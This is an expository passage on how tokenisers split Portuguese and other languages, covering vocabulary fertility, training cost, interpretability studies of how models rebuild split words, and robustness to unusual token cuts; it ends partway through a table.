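Much of a large multilingual vocabulary goes unused in any one language. Gubler encoded two megabytes of text in each of 100 languages and counted the different tokens that appeared. On average, GPT-2 used 16.8 per cent of its 50,257 entries, or about 8,400, and Gemma 3 used 5.3 per cent of its 262,145, or about 13,900. Gemma 3's vocabulary is about five times the size of GPT-2's, but it used only about 65 per cent more different tokens in the average language.

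A larger vocabulary helps when all its entries serve one language. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on a single language, and the larger vocabularies compressed text better.

### A vocabulary built for Portuguese

The Tucano 2 project, based at the University of Bonn, learned a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens from two million Portuguese texts, two million English ones and 975,000 samples of program code. *Tucano 2 Cool* compares it with the vocabularies of other models on 600,000 words of Portuguese:

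| Model | Vocabulary | Fertility | Proportion of words split | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano 2 | 49,152 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 2.88 |
| GlorIA | 50,258 | 1.58 | 0.47 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 1.91 | 0.61 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3 | 151,669 | 1.93 | 0.61 | 2.68 |
| Curió | 32,000 | 2.17 | 0.55 | 3.09 |
| Granite 3.3 | 49,152 | 2.29 | 0.63 | 2.52 |

Granite's vocabulary is the same size as Tucano 2's but produces 52 per cent more tokens. Tucano 2 and the Portuguese model GlorIA have the lowest fertility, and each has a vocabulary less than half the size of Llama 3.2's.

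Curió, another model adapted to Portuguese, has the second-worst fertility but the most characters per token, which is impossible on the same text under the formulas above. Multiplying the two columns gives 6.7 characters per word for Curió and 4.3 for Tucano 2, although the words are the same. The last column must therefore be something other than total characters divided by total tokens, perhaps a different kind of average. The paper's summary also lists Tucano 2 as having the most characters per token, which contradicts the paper's own table.

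The column for split words has a similar problem. Every split word takes at least two tokens, so fertility cannot be lower than 1 plus the proportion of words split. For Tucano 2 that minimum is 1.56, above the reported fertility of 1.51. The fertility column is the reliable one, because it matches the paper's total token count (906,049 tokens / 600,000 words = 1.51).

### Why the studies give different levels

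Ovcharov's average of 1.53 tokens per Portuguese word and Tucano 2's 1.51 come from different texts, so their closeness doesn't show that a vocabulary made for Portuguese gains little. Qwen3's vocabulary, which appears in both studies, takes at most 1.70 tokens per Portuguese word in Ovcharov's sample and 1.93 in Tucano 2's. Ovcharov's average also includes tokenisers that handle Portuguese better than Qwen3's does.

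The kind of text alone can account for a difference of this size. In Ovcharov's tests on Ukrainian, Llama 4 Maverick's tokeniser used 2.16 tokens per word on news and 2.52 on Wikipedia, which has more names, technical terms and foreign words. The six tokenisers ranked in the same order on both, so the ranking seems to carry over from one text to another much better than the number of tokens per word does.

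*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) reports still higher figures from Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The 24 tokenisers it covers use between 1.8 and 2.4 tokens per Portuguese word, and Qwen3's uses 2.1. Part of the increase probably comes from the counting method. Chiu's formula tokenises each word separately, without the space in front of it, but many vocabularies store common words together with that space. The same effect split *Gosto* at the start of the cheese sentence.

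The product check supports this explanation. For Chiu's English sample, fertility times characters per token is 8.0 for Qwen3 and 6.5 for Llama 2, whose tokeniser adds a space to the start of any text. Chiu's fertility figures are therefore probably too high for running text, and more so for some vocabularies than for others.

### What the extra tokens cost

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, its context length. At 4,096 tokens, a Portuguese text can be about 2,700 words long with Tucano 2's vocabulary and about 2,100 with Qwen3's. For texts within the limit, the number of comparisons between tokens in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Portuguese text takes 28 per cent more tokens with Qwen3's vocabulary than with Tucano 2's, so it requires about 63 per cent more comparisons. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the number of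 tokens.

*Tucano 2 Cool* estimates that its vocabulary saves about 30 per cent of the computation needed to train a model of roughly a billion parameters, compared with Qwen3's. Fertility accounts for less than that, since 1.51 is only 21.8 per cent below 1.93. The paper's appendix gives the formula behind the estimate:

C = 96 × l × h² × (1 + s/(6h) + V/(16lh)) × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, l the number of layers, h the number of values the model holds for each token, s the length of the text in tokens, V the size of the vocabulary and D the number of training tokens. The 1 in the brackets stands for the feed-forward blocks and the fixed part of attention, and s/(6h) for the comparisons between tokens. The last term, V/(16lh), stands for the scores the model computes in training for every vocabulary entry at every position, so a larger vocabulary requires more operations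 per token.

The example model has 28 layers, 1,536 values per token and texts of 4,096 tokens.

| | Tucano 2's vocabulary | Qwen3's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between tokens, s/(6h) | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Vocabulary, V/(16lh) | 0.071 | 0.220 |
| Whole bracket | 1.516 | 1.665 |
| Training tokens | 755 billion | 965 billion |
| Operations | 7.26 × 10²¹ | 1.02 × 10²² |

With Tucano 2's vocabulary, the model processes 21.8 per cent fewer tokens, and each token takes 8.9 per cent less computation. Multiplying 0.782 by 0.911 gives 0.712, a reduction of 28.8 per cent, which the paper rounds to 30. The paper describes the training text as 500 billion tokens, but its results follow only if 500 billion is multiplied by the fertility (tokens per word), so the figure must count words.

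Because of the vocabulary term, a higher token count does not always mean more computation. Curió's vocabulary produces 12 per cent more Portuguese tokens than Qwen3's, but it is so much smaller that the two estimates are almost equal, at 1.03 × 10²² and 1.02 × 10²² operations. Tilde's *Tokenizer Bench*, a comparison of token counts on parallel text, warns that its counts leave out the effect of vocabulary size on the network.

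The saving is smaller in a larger model. With 32 layers and 4,096 values per token, the dimensions of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the vocabulary accounts for a smaller share of the total, and the formula gives a saving of about 25 per cent.

The estimate also assumes that the training text is all Portuguese, but Tucano 2 trained on English and code as well. On 600,000 words mixed in proportions representative of that training, the paper reports a fertility of 1.48 for Tucano 2 and 1.60 for Qwen3. With these figures, the same formula gives a saving of about 16 per cent, a little over half the headline figure.

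When a commercial model charges by the token, fragmentation makes the same text more expensive. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain others, in 30 languages. They report between 1.4 and 1.9 tokens per word for English, Portuguese and five other western European languages. Claude Opus 4.8 was an outlier, averaging about 50 per cent more tokens per word than the median.

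Costs did not follow these figures closely. Playing all the games in Portuguese cost 45 per cent more than in English with GPT-5.4 and 26 per cent more with Claude Opus 4.8. Portuguese was cheaper with six of the seven openly available models. Portuguese words do not take fewer tokens than English ones, so the lower cost probably comes from how much the models wrote and how many games they broke off early.

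### Does fertility predict performance?

Fertility is an average, so it cannot show whether a vocabulary cuts most words in two or keeps the common ones whole and breaks the rest into many pieces. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, propose the single-token retention rate to fill this gap:

retention rate = words kept as a single token ÷ all words × 100

On ordinary text, the rate is the share of words that the tokeniser does not split. Nayeem and colleagues apply it to a list of 1,000 common words and their translations, so each word counts once however often people use it. The list covers seven languages, but not Portuguese. All six tokenisers in the study kept most of the English words whole, while Hindi had the lowest rate with each of them. The case for the measure is that about 2,000 common words make up 80 to 85 per cent of ordinary written English. But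 Nayeem and colleagues did not test whether a higher rate goes with better performance.

Chiu first tested this in English and found that, across 22 models, none of the tokeniser measures was reliably related to scores on six benchmarks. The result is little evidence about the effect of fragmentation, because the tokenisers differ too little in English, with fertility between 1.4 and 1.7. Larger models also tend to have both better tokenisers and higher scores, which makes the effect of the tokeniser hard to separate from that of model size.

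The multilingual test gave a different result. Chiu analysed the scores of seven models on MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult exam questions, in 11 languages including Portuguese, controlling for model size and other differences between models. A retention rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a score 5.7 points higher, a relation very unlikely to be due to chance. The relation with fertility was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

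One likely reason is that Chiu counts words by spaces, and Japanese, Chinese and Thai are written without spaces between words. Japanese has at least 36 tokens per "word" with every tokeniser, which reflects the lack of spaces more than the vocabulary. When Chiu excluded these three languages, all the measures were strongly related to the scores. Fertility may therefore be a fair guide among languages that use spaces, including Portuguese.

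It is harder to tell whether fragmentation causes the lower scores. A company that collects more text in a language usually also gives that language more vocabulary entries, and either could raise the scores. Chiu tried to separate the two by using the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a proxy for the amount of training text. The effect of the retention rate fell from 5.7 to 4.3 points but remained clear. The evidence for an effect of fertility, already short of significance, became weaker (p = 0.14). The proxy is rough, since most training text comes from elsewhere on the web.

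Chiu also compared five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which share one vocabulary and one mixture of training text. A tenfold increase in size raised the English score by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8. This vocabulary keeps 64 per cent of English words whole and 4 per cent of Hindi words. Across the 11 languages, those with higher retention rates tended to gain more from size (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Qwen2.5 presumably saw far more English than Hindi, so this comparison still can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the amount of training text.

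Comparing models in a single language avoids that difficulty, but the models themselves also differ. Ovcharov gave seven models 347 multiple-choice questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest fertility and the best score, 57.3 per cent. Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron Super 3 had almost identical fertility (3.06 and 3.08) but scored 51.0 and 27.7 per cent. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between fertility and score was −0.43, which is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance with so few models.

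Among the strongest models in the dialogue games, scores are even less connected to fertility, the number of tokens per word. GPT-5.4 scored 85.9 out of 100 in Portuguese, 91.8 in Latvian and 93.6 in Finnish, although Latvian and Finnish take nearly twice as many tokens per word as Portuguese. Each score comes from a single run, and native speakers did not check the Portuguese version of the games, so small differences mean little. But high fertility did not prevent a strong result.

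Across the 30 languages, the scores of the openly available models correlated with the amount of web text in each language, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Hakimov and colleagues call fertility "a downstream symptom rather than a cause", because a language with little text gets few vocabulary entries and the models also learn less of it.

The results from GPT-5.4 do not rule out a smaller effect, because a company can make up for a poor vocabulary with more training. Rust and colleagues compared multilingual encoders in 2021 and found that better tokenisation went with better results. To isolate the effect, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenisers. According to Chiu, the *TokSuite* project trained 14 such models. A larger collection, *Tokenizer ablations*, contains 220 models trained from scratch with the same design, text, document order and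 settings, but with 94 different tokenisers. Fifty-four of the models belong to a cross-lingual study.

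## How a model rebuilds words from their pieces

GPT-5.4 did well in Finnish even though its tokeniser splits Finnish words into many pieces. The usual explanation for such results is detokenisation, in which the network's layers combine the pieces until the values at one position represent the whole word, much as if the vocabulary had contained it. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from English.

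### Splitting words that the vocabulary holds whole

A word that the vocabulary always splits is hard to study because there is no whole-word version to compare the result with. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, avoid this problem by splitting words that have their own token. Llama 2 7B has one token for *table*, but its vocabulary also contains *ta* and *ble*. They gave the model 8,933 English words, each once whole and once in pieces.

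They then compared the values at the last piece with the values at the whole-word token, in the second-to-last of the model's 32 layers. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two lists of values. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Folder* split as *fo* + *lder* scores 0.94, while *food* split as *fo* + *od* scores 0.51.

Canonicity also tracks how often the model predicts the same next token after the split word as after the whole word. The most likely next token was the same 78 per cent of the time in the fifth of words with the highest scores, and 24 per cent in the lowest fifth.

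Splitting a word between its stem and ending can work worse than splitting it elsewhere. When *advanced* is split into *ad* + *vanced*, Llama 2 predicts almost the same continuations as for the whole word, such as *technology*. When it is split into *advance* + *d*, the model predicts *raft* and *iet*, apparently treating the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*. A likely reason is that *vanced* occurs in hardly any other word, so it almost identifies *advanced* by itself, whereas *d* could belong to many words. Both splits are artificial, so the model encountered neither in training. This example does not show that grammatical splits are worse in general.

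### Attention passes on the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last

To find which parts of the network join word pieces, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching. They ran the model on two inputs, copied the output of one component from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the second run then behaved like the first, the copied output carried the information responsible for that behaviour.

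Busigin and Pinter chose inputs in pairs. For example, Llama 2 rebuilds *poor* well from *po* + *or* (0.91) but *error* badly from *err* + *or* (0.48). The last piece is the same, so any difference between the two runs at *or* has to come from the first piece, through attention. When they copied the attention output at *or* from the *poor* run into the *error* run, the representations in later layers moved towards *poor*, although the input was still *err* + *or*.

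The effect was largest in layer 1, which is the second layer because numbering starts at zero. Similarity to the copied word averaged about 0.43 in an untouched failing run and 0.95 in a successful one. Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53 per cent of that gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71.

They also made pairs that share the first piece, such as *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*. For these pairs, attention has almost the same information to pass on in both runs, and copying it from one run to the other changed almost nothing.

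| Output copied in layer 1 | Same last piece (*po* + *or*, *err* + *or*) | Same first piece (*fo* + *lder*, *fo* + *od*) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% of the gap closed | 1% |
| MLP | less than 28% | 53% |

The two 53 per cent figures come from different experiments and match by coincidence. The MLP result is weaker evidence for joining, because the MLP's output also reflects the last piece, which differs between *lder* and *od*. A deletion test also supports joining. Setting the MLP's output in layer 1 to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, while doing the same in any layer after layer 3 left it above 0.93.

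Attention also passes information between neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the test on phrases such as *the cat* and *a cat*, which need no joining. Copying the attention output closed 6 per cent of the gap for these phrases, compared with 51 per cent for split words on the same measure. Three of attention's parallel units, called heads, produce most of the effect, but their output aligns only slightly with the embedding of the whole word (a cosine of 0.053), and the MLP produces the rest of the whole-word representation.

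If the same process applies to *Gosto* in the cheese sentence, attention brings some information about *G* to the position of *osto*, where the MLP combines it with *osto*.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces need more layers to rebuild. Busigin and Pinter found that the last position first holds enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap at layer 2 for words in two pieces and at layer 6 for words in six. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

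The middle pieces help by relaying information from the first piece to the last. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the values at all the middle positions with those from a failing run, canonicity fell by up to 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in five-piece words.

They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, but the depth depended on how a model represents the order of its tokens. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, learn a separate set of values for first place, second place and so on, and they needed 5 to 10 layers. Models with rotary positions, such as Llama, build the distance between two tokens directly into attention, and they needed 1 to 5. Size, vocabulary and training text did not explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with access to distances can find the previous token in a single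 step. The study covers generative models, so it doesn't show how BERTimbau, which has BERT's learned absolute positions, joins its pieces.

A simple test on the early layers can predict whether the joining will succeed. Given one well-rebuilt and one badly rebuilt word, the test used the values at layer 2 of Llama 2 to tell which was which 94 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent when the words appeared in Wikipedia sentences. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60 per cent of words, which made the task easier.

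### The inner lexicon

A model needs another method for words that have no token of their own. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) propose that a model has an inner lexicon, a stock of words it can recognise from their pieces, which extends beyond the tokeniser's vocabulary.

Their first evidence is that Llama 2 7B represents real words and nonwords differently. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping endings such as *ing* at the end. In the first layers, the model's internal values at the last piece barely separated the two groups. By layer 13, a simple classifier that compares each item with its nearest neighbours was right 89 per cent of the time. The same classifier was right only 61 per cent of the time on the second-to-last piece, so the signal appears when the word is complete.

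Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model could write out a word from the values at its last piece. They inserted those values as a single item X into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The model wrote out 64 per cent of words with values from layers 5 to 7, and 77.4 per cent with values from at least one layer. It never wrote out the other 22.6 per cent, which Kaplan and colleagues take as a hint that the inner lexicon does not contain those words. A failure could also come from the test itself, which requires the model to write every piece correctly.

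The MLP is also central to rebuilding split words. Llama 2 named a country's capital correctly 95 per cent of the time when the country's name was whole and 88 per cent when Kaplan and colleagues split it in two. They then deleted the MLP outputs that pointed to the country's name, which occurred in about 5 per cent of layers. The score fell to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they deleted the same number of outputs at random.

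Kaplan and colleagues argue that the MLP retrieves the word from a memory stored in its weights, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it computes the word from the pieces. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity rose smoothly up to the normal strength and then declined. They say the lack of a threshold rules out retrieval of separate entries. This test seems weak on that point, because gradually scaling up a retrieved set of values and adding it back in would also produce a smooth curve.

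### Words the model has rarely seen

Neither group tested Portuguese, so what follows is inference. The disagreement matters most for rare words. If the MLP retrieves words from memory, it has no entry for a word that hardly occurred in training. If it computes them, the model may handle an unfamiliar word whose pieces are familiar. A split such as *conversa* + *ram* would then work fairly well, since *-ram* marks "they" in thousands of verbs, while *despa* + *cho* would give the model little to compute with.

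Every word in Busigin and Pinter's experiments has its own token, so it appeared whole many times in the model's training text. They note that their method excludes rare words, technical terms and names, for which rebuilding arguably matters most. Many Portuguese words also lack their own token in an English vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues cover words without their own token, but only in English, the main language of Llama 2's training text. More than a fifth of the split words they tested never came out whole, and the share is probably higher in a language that makes up much less of the training text. A model trained on a great deal of Portuguese should do better, even if the words are split the same way.

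Portuguese words that resemble English ones may be a special case. Kaplan and colleagues added typos to English words and found that, for 66 per cent of them, the values at the last piece matched the correctly spelled word in at least one layer. An English model might therefore rebuild *nacional* as something close to *national*, which would help. The same process would mislead it on *pretender*, which means "to intend" in Portuguese.

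### Early layers busy with Arabic

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for signs that models trained on several languages rebuild words from their pieces. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90, 70, 50 or 20 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. All four models used the same vocabulary, which the group built from equal amounts of text in each language.

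A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the MLPs of the first. It breaks their output into thousands of separate features, few of which are active at any moment, so that a researcher can trace which features lead to a prediction. Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly its activity is spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the feature's activity in each language, and the sum runs over the five languages. After rescaling, a feature that responds only to French scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

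The scores were low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. The first layers thus deal mostly with one language at a time, the middle layers mostly use features shared across languages, and the last layers turn the result back into a particular language. The pattern held for all four English shares, and also in a model trained with no English at all. It did not appear in a smaller set of models with only four layers.

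The early layers had more rebuilding to do in Arabic than in English. Although the vocabulary came from balanced text, it used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, and Harrasse and colleagues judged 89 per cent of the Arabic pieces to be meaningless, against 58 per cent of the English ones. For example, the word for "the radar" became *al-r* + *ad* + *ar*. They report that the layers up to layer 3 were occupied with rebuilding Arabic words. These models use learned absolute positions, which Busigin and Pinter found slower for rebuilding words, so a model like Llama, which does not use them, might finish in an earlier layer.

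Harrasse and colleagues then asked whether splitting words weakens the model's later processing. For a prompt such as *Football, cycling, baseball are all*, they located the group of features that leads to the answer "sports" and measured edge strength, meaning how strongly the embeddings of the input tokens activate that group. In a case study of the model with 20 per cent English, languages with more splitting had weaker edges (r = −0.82).

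A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Squaring this one gives 0.67, so differences in splitting are associated with about two thirds of the variation in edge strength. This does not show that splitting weakens the edges. Arabic also differs from English in script and grammar, which could affect both splitting and edge strength. The amount of text could also play a part. If Arabic and English each supply a fifth of the tokens, Arabic supplies about 22 per cent fewer words, because each word uses more tokens. If each point is one language, there are only five points, and chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in eleven.

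When Harrasse and colleagues artificially strengthened the "sports" features for the Arabic prompt, the model gave the right answer. This shows that weak features caused the mistake, but not why they were weak.

Changing only the vocabulary is a better way to test for cause. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of a billion parameters each, on one or two of the same five languages. Every model had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, but the number of languages sharing that vocabulary was 419, 20, five or two. When fewer languages share a vocabulary, each one gets more entries and its words are split into fewer pieces.

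When the vocabulary split words less, models matched sentences to their translations in earlier layers. In each layer, von Rad and colleagues checked whether a sentence's nearest match in the other language was its translation. For English and German, this first held for at least 90 per cent of sentences at layer 13 with the vocabulary for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with the vocabulary for two, which splits words less. With less splitting, the answers to factual questions also became readable in earlier layers. Splitting therefore delays the point at which a model has a usable representation. But the delay did little harm by their measure of transfer, which is how much training on a second language improves prediction in the first. On that measure, all the vocabularies came within half a percentage point of the average.

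### Split dates

Dates are a useful test of whether models recover from splitting, because there is a clear right way to cut them, into day, month and year. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, translated 750 English questions about dates and time zones into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each in four date formats. They gave the resulting 15,000 questions to 20 models and scored how badly each tokeniser breaks up the dates:

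F = 0.2 × S + 0.2 × L + 0.1 × ΔN + 0.5 × θ

S is 1 if the tokeniser cuts through a unit such as the year, and L is 1 if it loses a separator. ΔN is the number of extra tokens, and θ measures how far the tokens depart from the ideal units. The weights come from people's ratings of how severe different cuts are. Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser splits every digit. It keeps the German *Oktober* whole but cuts the Hausa *Oktoba* into *O* + *kt* + *oba*. The German date scores 0.50 and the Hausa one 0.78. The score is somewhat erratic, since *October 10, 2034* gets 0.53 and *10 October 2034* gets 0.75, although the tokeniser treats the digits and the month the same way in both.

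Models whose tokenisers broke up dates more were less accurate at date arithmetic in Hausa (r = −0.97) and Arabic (r = −0.89), but the correlation was weak in English (r = −0.17). In a regression on all three tasks, fragmentation also predicted errors in Arabic and Hausa but had almost no relation to accuracy in English, German and Chinese. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models learn to join date fragments in languages where those fragments are common in the training text.

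There are exceptions even in Hausa. Gemma 3's tokeniser ties for the highest average fragmentation of Hausa dates, at 0.33, yet Gemma 3 4B was the most accurate open model in Hausa over the three tasks, at 46.3 per cent. The results are correlations, and only two languages represent all those with little text. Portuguese was not among the five languages tested, but it has plenty of text, so it would probably behave more like German than Hausa.

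### Cuts that the model has never seen

A tokeniser always cuts a given text in the same way, called its canonical tokenisation, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. The six-letter word *queijo* has five gaps between its letters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible segmentations if the vocabulary contains every piece. These average 3.5 pieces each, so a segmentation picked at random is usually much finer than the canonical one.

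Researchers use such random cuts to test how much a model depends on its tokeniser. The cuts produce combinations of pieces that are new to the model. Ordinary tokenisation with an English vocabulary splits a given Portuguese word into the same pieces every time, in training and afterwards, so the model can learn the combination.

Models cope surprisingly well when English text is split into different tokens from the usual ones. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on the prompts of 20 English benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4 per cent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 per cent. When the prompts were split into single characters, the figures were 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent.

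All three models had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Models without it failed badly, producing text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model take in the meaning but treat the odd cuts as spelling mistakes. A model that only continues text imitates the mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model writes its answer in normal spelling. Portuguese models that have had only continued pretraining may lack this protection.

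*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside models that receive English one character at a time. It compares the models' internal values at each layer with the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary, and counts how many of the text's normal tokens appear among the five closest matches at any position. The table shows the results on a set of easy science questions.

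| Model | Normal score | Change with single characters | Normal tokens recovered (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9% |

The models rebuild many words from single characters, but how many they rebuild does not predict how well they do. Llama 3.2 3B recovers more tokens than Qwen2.5 7B but loses about fifteen times as many points. Timing seems to matter more. Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest late. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered tokens from the values, scores fell sharply if they started in the early layers but changed little if they started late. They also found that blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced the number of tokens recovered. This agrees with Busigin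 and Pinter that the early layers join the characters through attention.

Larger Qwen2.5 models lost less accuracy when text was split into single characters. On the same questions, the drop was 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Yang and colleagues did not test other languages.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tests three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and science questions.

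| Model | Average normal score | Relative drop, random cuts | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Both this study and that of Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. With random cuts, it lost 12.3 per cent of its performance in English and 23.8 per cent across the 27 languages. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but English results are clearly not a reliable guide to other languages.

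The Portuguese results depend heavily on the model. On science questions, Llama's Portuguese score drops substantially as words are split into smaller pieces, as do its German and French scores. Qwen's Portuguese score stays close to normal even when the pieces are very small. Both models received the same questions, so the language alone cannot explain the difference.

Finer cuts also make the text longer, which could itself cause the drop. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi used only random cuts that added no more than 5 per cent to the number of tokens. A selection of the results:

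| Language | Normal cut | Random cut of nearly equal length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Spanish | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Portuguese | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |

They do not name the model for this test, though the scores match Qwen3 8B's averages. They conclude that the gap largely persists and that where words are cut matters apart from length. For Portuguese, the loss is only 1.4 points. The test also changes the tokenisation of some languages more than others. Re-cutting a single-token word always adds a token, so a limit on length leaves most of these words intact, and the test mainly changes words that were already split. Hungarian has many split words and English has few, which may explain part of the difference.

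Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more fragmentation are more sensitive to random cuts, but their analysis of individual questions only partly supports this. Among questions with the same result in their normal form, each extra token per word in that form lowered the odds of a correct answer after re-cutting by about two thirds in English, but by only about 13 per cent in Basque and Italian. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of vocabulary, amount of training text and other factors.

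Random cuts are artificial, but changing a trained model's vocabulary has a similar effect, because it splits familiar words into new pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi tried to prepare Qwen3 8B for this by fine-tuning it on 1,116 English science questions, each repeated 30 times with different cuts. The average score over all languages rose from 78.3 to 81.8 with normal cuts and from 71.8 to 74.8 with random ones. Most of the gain came from repetition. Thirty identical copies with the normal cut raised the scores to 81.2 and 73.7, so varying the cuts added only 0.6 and 1.1 points. Fine-tuning did not reduce the relative drop under random cuts, which stayed at about 8.6 per cent.

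## Which learned patterns survive when an English model meets altered text

Splitting words at random points changes only the tokens, but moving a model from English to Portuguese also changes the words and their order. To separate these effects, several groups have altered one property of a text at a time, mostly in English, and measured how much of a trained model's ability remains.

### English with one thing changed

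Wu and colleagues tested models on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. They altered the training and test sentences of each task in the same way, fine-tuned an English model on the altered training sentences and compared its scores with those for ordinary English. Their main model was RoBERTa, an English encoder that Facebook released in 2019. DeBERTa, another English encoder, and the multilingual XLM-R gave similar results.

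To change the word order, they used software that rearranges noun phrases and verb phrases to match the statistics of another language. One version followed French order, one followed Japanese, and one combined French order in noun phrases with Japanese order in verb phrases. Two harsher versions reversed each sentence or put its words in random order. Every word kept its tokens and their embeddings. French order is the nearest of these to Portuguese, which also puts most adjectives after the noun. The printed example of French order ends with the verb *unfolds*, as a Japanese sentence would, so the French and Japanese labels may be swapped. The two versions score almost the same, so a swap would barely affect the results.

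To remove word identity, the researchers kept the text unchanged and either reset the embedding table to random values or shuffled it so that each word received another word's values.

To change how text is split, Wu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's tokeniser with that of BERT or ALBERT, both English, or with a French or a Dutch one. The Dutch tokeniser splits one test sentence of 21 words and two punctuation marks into 47 pieces, with *unfolds* becoming *u* + *n* + *f* + *old* + *s*. The old embeddings are useless with a new tokeniser, so Wu and colleagues reset them in all four conditions.

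They ran every test twice, once with direct fine-tuning and once after continued pretraining on 15 million tokens of Wikipedia text altered in the same way. That is 0.45 per cent of RoBERTa's original training text, and about as much as a standard web corpus holds for Yiddish. Averaging the nine task scores, where 1 is perfect, gives these results:

| Condition | Direct fine-tuning | After continued pretraining |
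|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| French word order | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Japanese word order | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| French noun phrases, Japanese verb phrases | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Reversed sentences | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random order | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Embeddings shuffled (two versions) | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.66, 0.65 |
| Embeddings reset, RoBERTa's tokeniser | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings reset, BERT's tokeniser | 0.49 | 0.65 |
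| Embeddings reset, ALBERT's tokeniser | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings reset, French tokeniser | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Embeddings reset, Dutch tokeniser | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The last six rows depend on a correction to the column headings in the paper's score table. In the paper's text, shuffled embeddings do much better than reset ones in direct fine-tuning, but the printed headings assign that advantage to the French and Dutch tokenisers. The scores fit the text if the seven headings run in the order reset, BERT, ALBERT, French, Dutch and then the two kinds of shuffling. After continued pretraining, all seven columns are within a point and a half of each other, so the order hardly matters there.

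On English text rearranged into French word order, RoBERTa came within two points of its normal average after training on 15 million tokens. When it lost its embeddings, it stayed about 14 points below that average. Wu and colleagues call the embeddings the "high-order bit" of transfer and tokenisation a "lower-order bit", which has little effect until the model has good embeddings.

They also conclude that continued pretraining helps least with lost embeddings. This is true of shuffled embeddings, which gained one to three points. Reset embeddings gained 16 to 18 points, far more than any word-order condition, but started so low that they only caught up with the shuffled ones.

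### What the tasks need

Putting words in random order destroys information that training cannot restore, yet RoBERTa kept most of its score. This is probably because most GLUE tasks depend little on word order. The table gives scores for direct fine-tuning, then for fine-tuning after continued pretraining.

| Task | Ordinary English | French order | Random order | Embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
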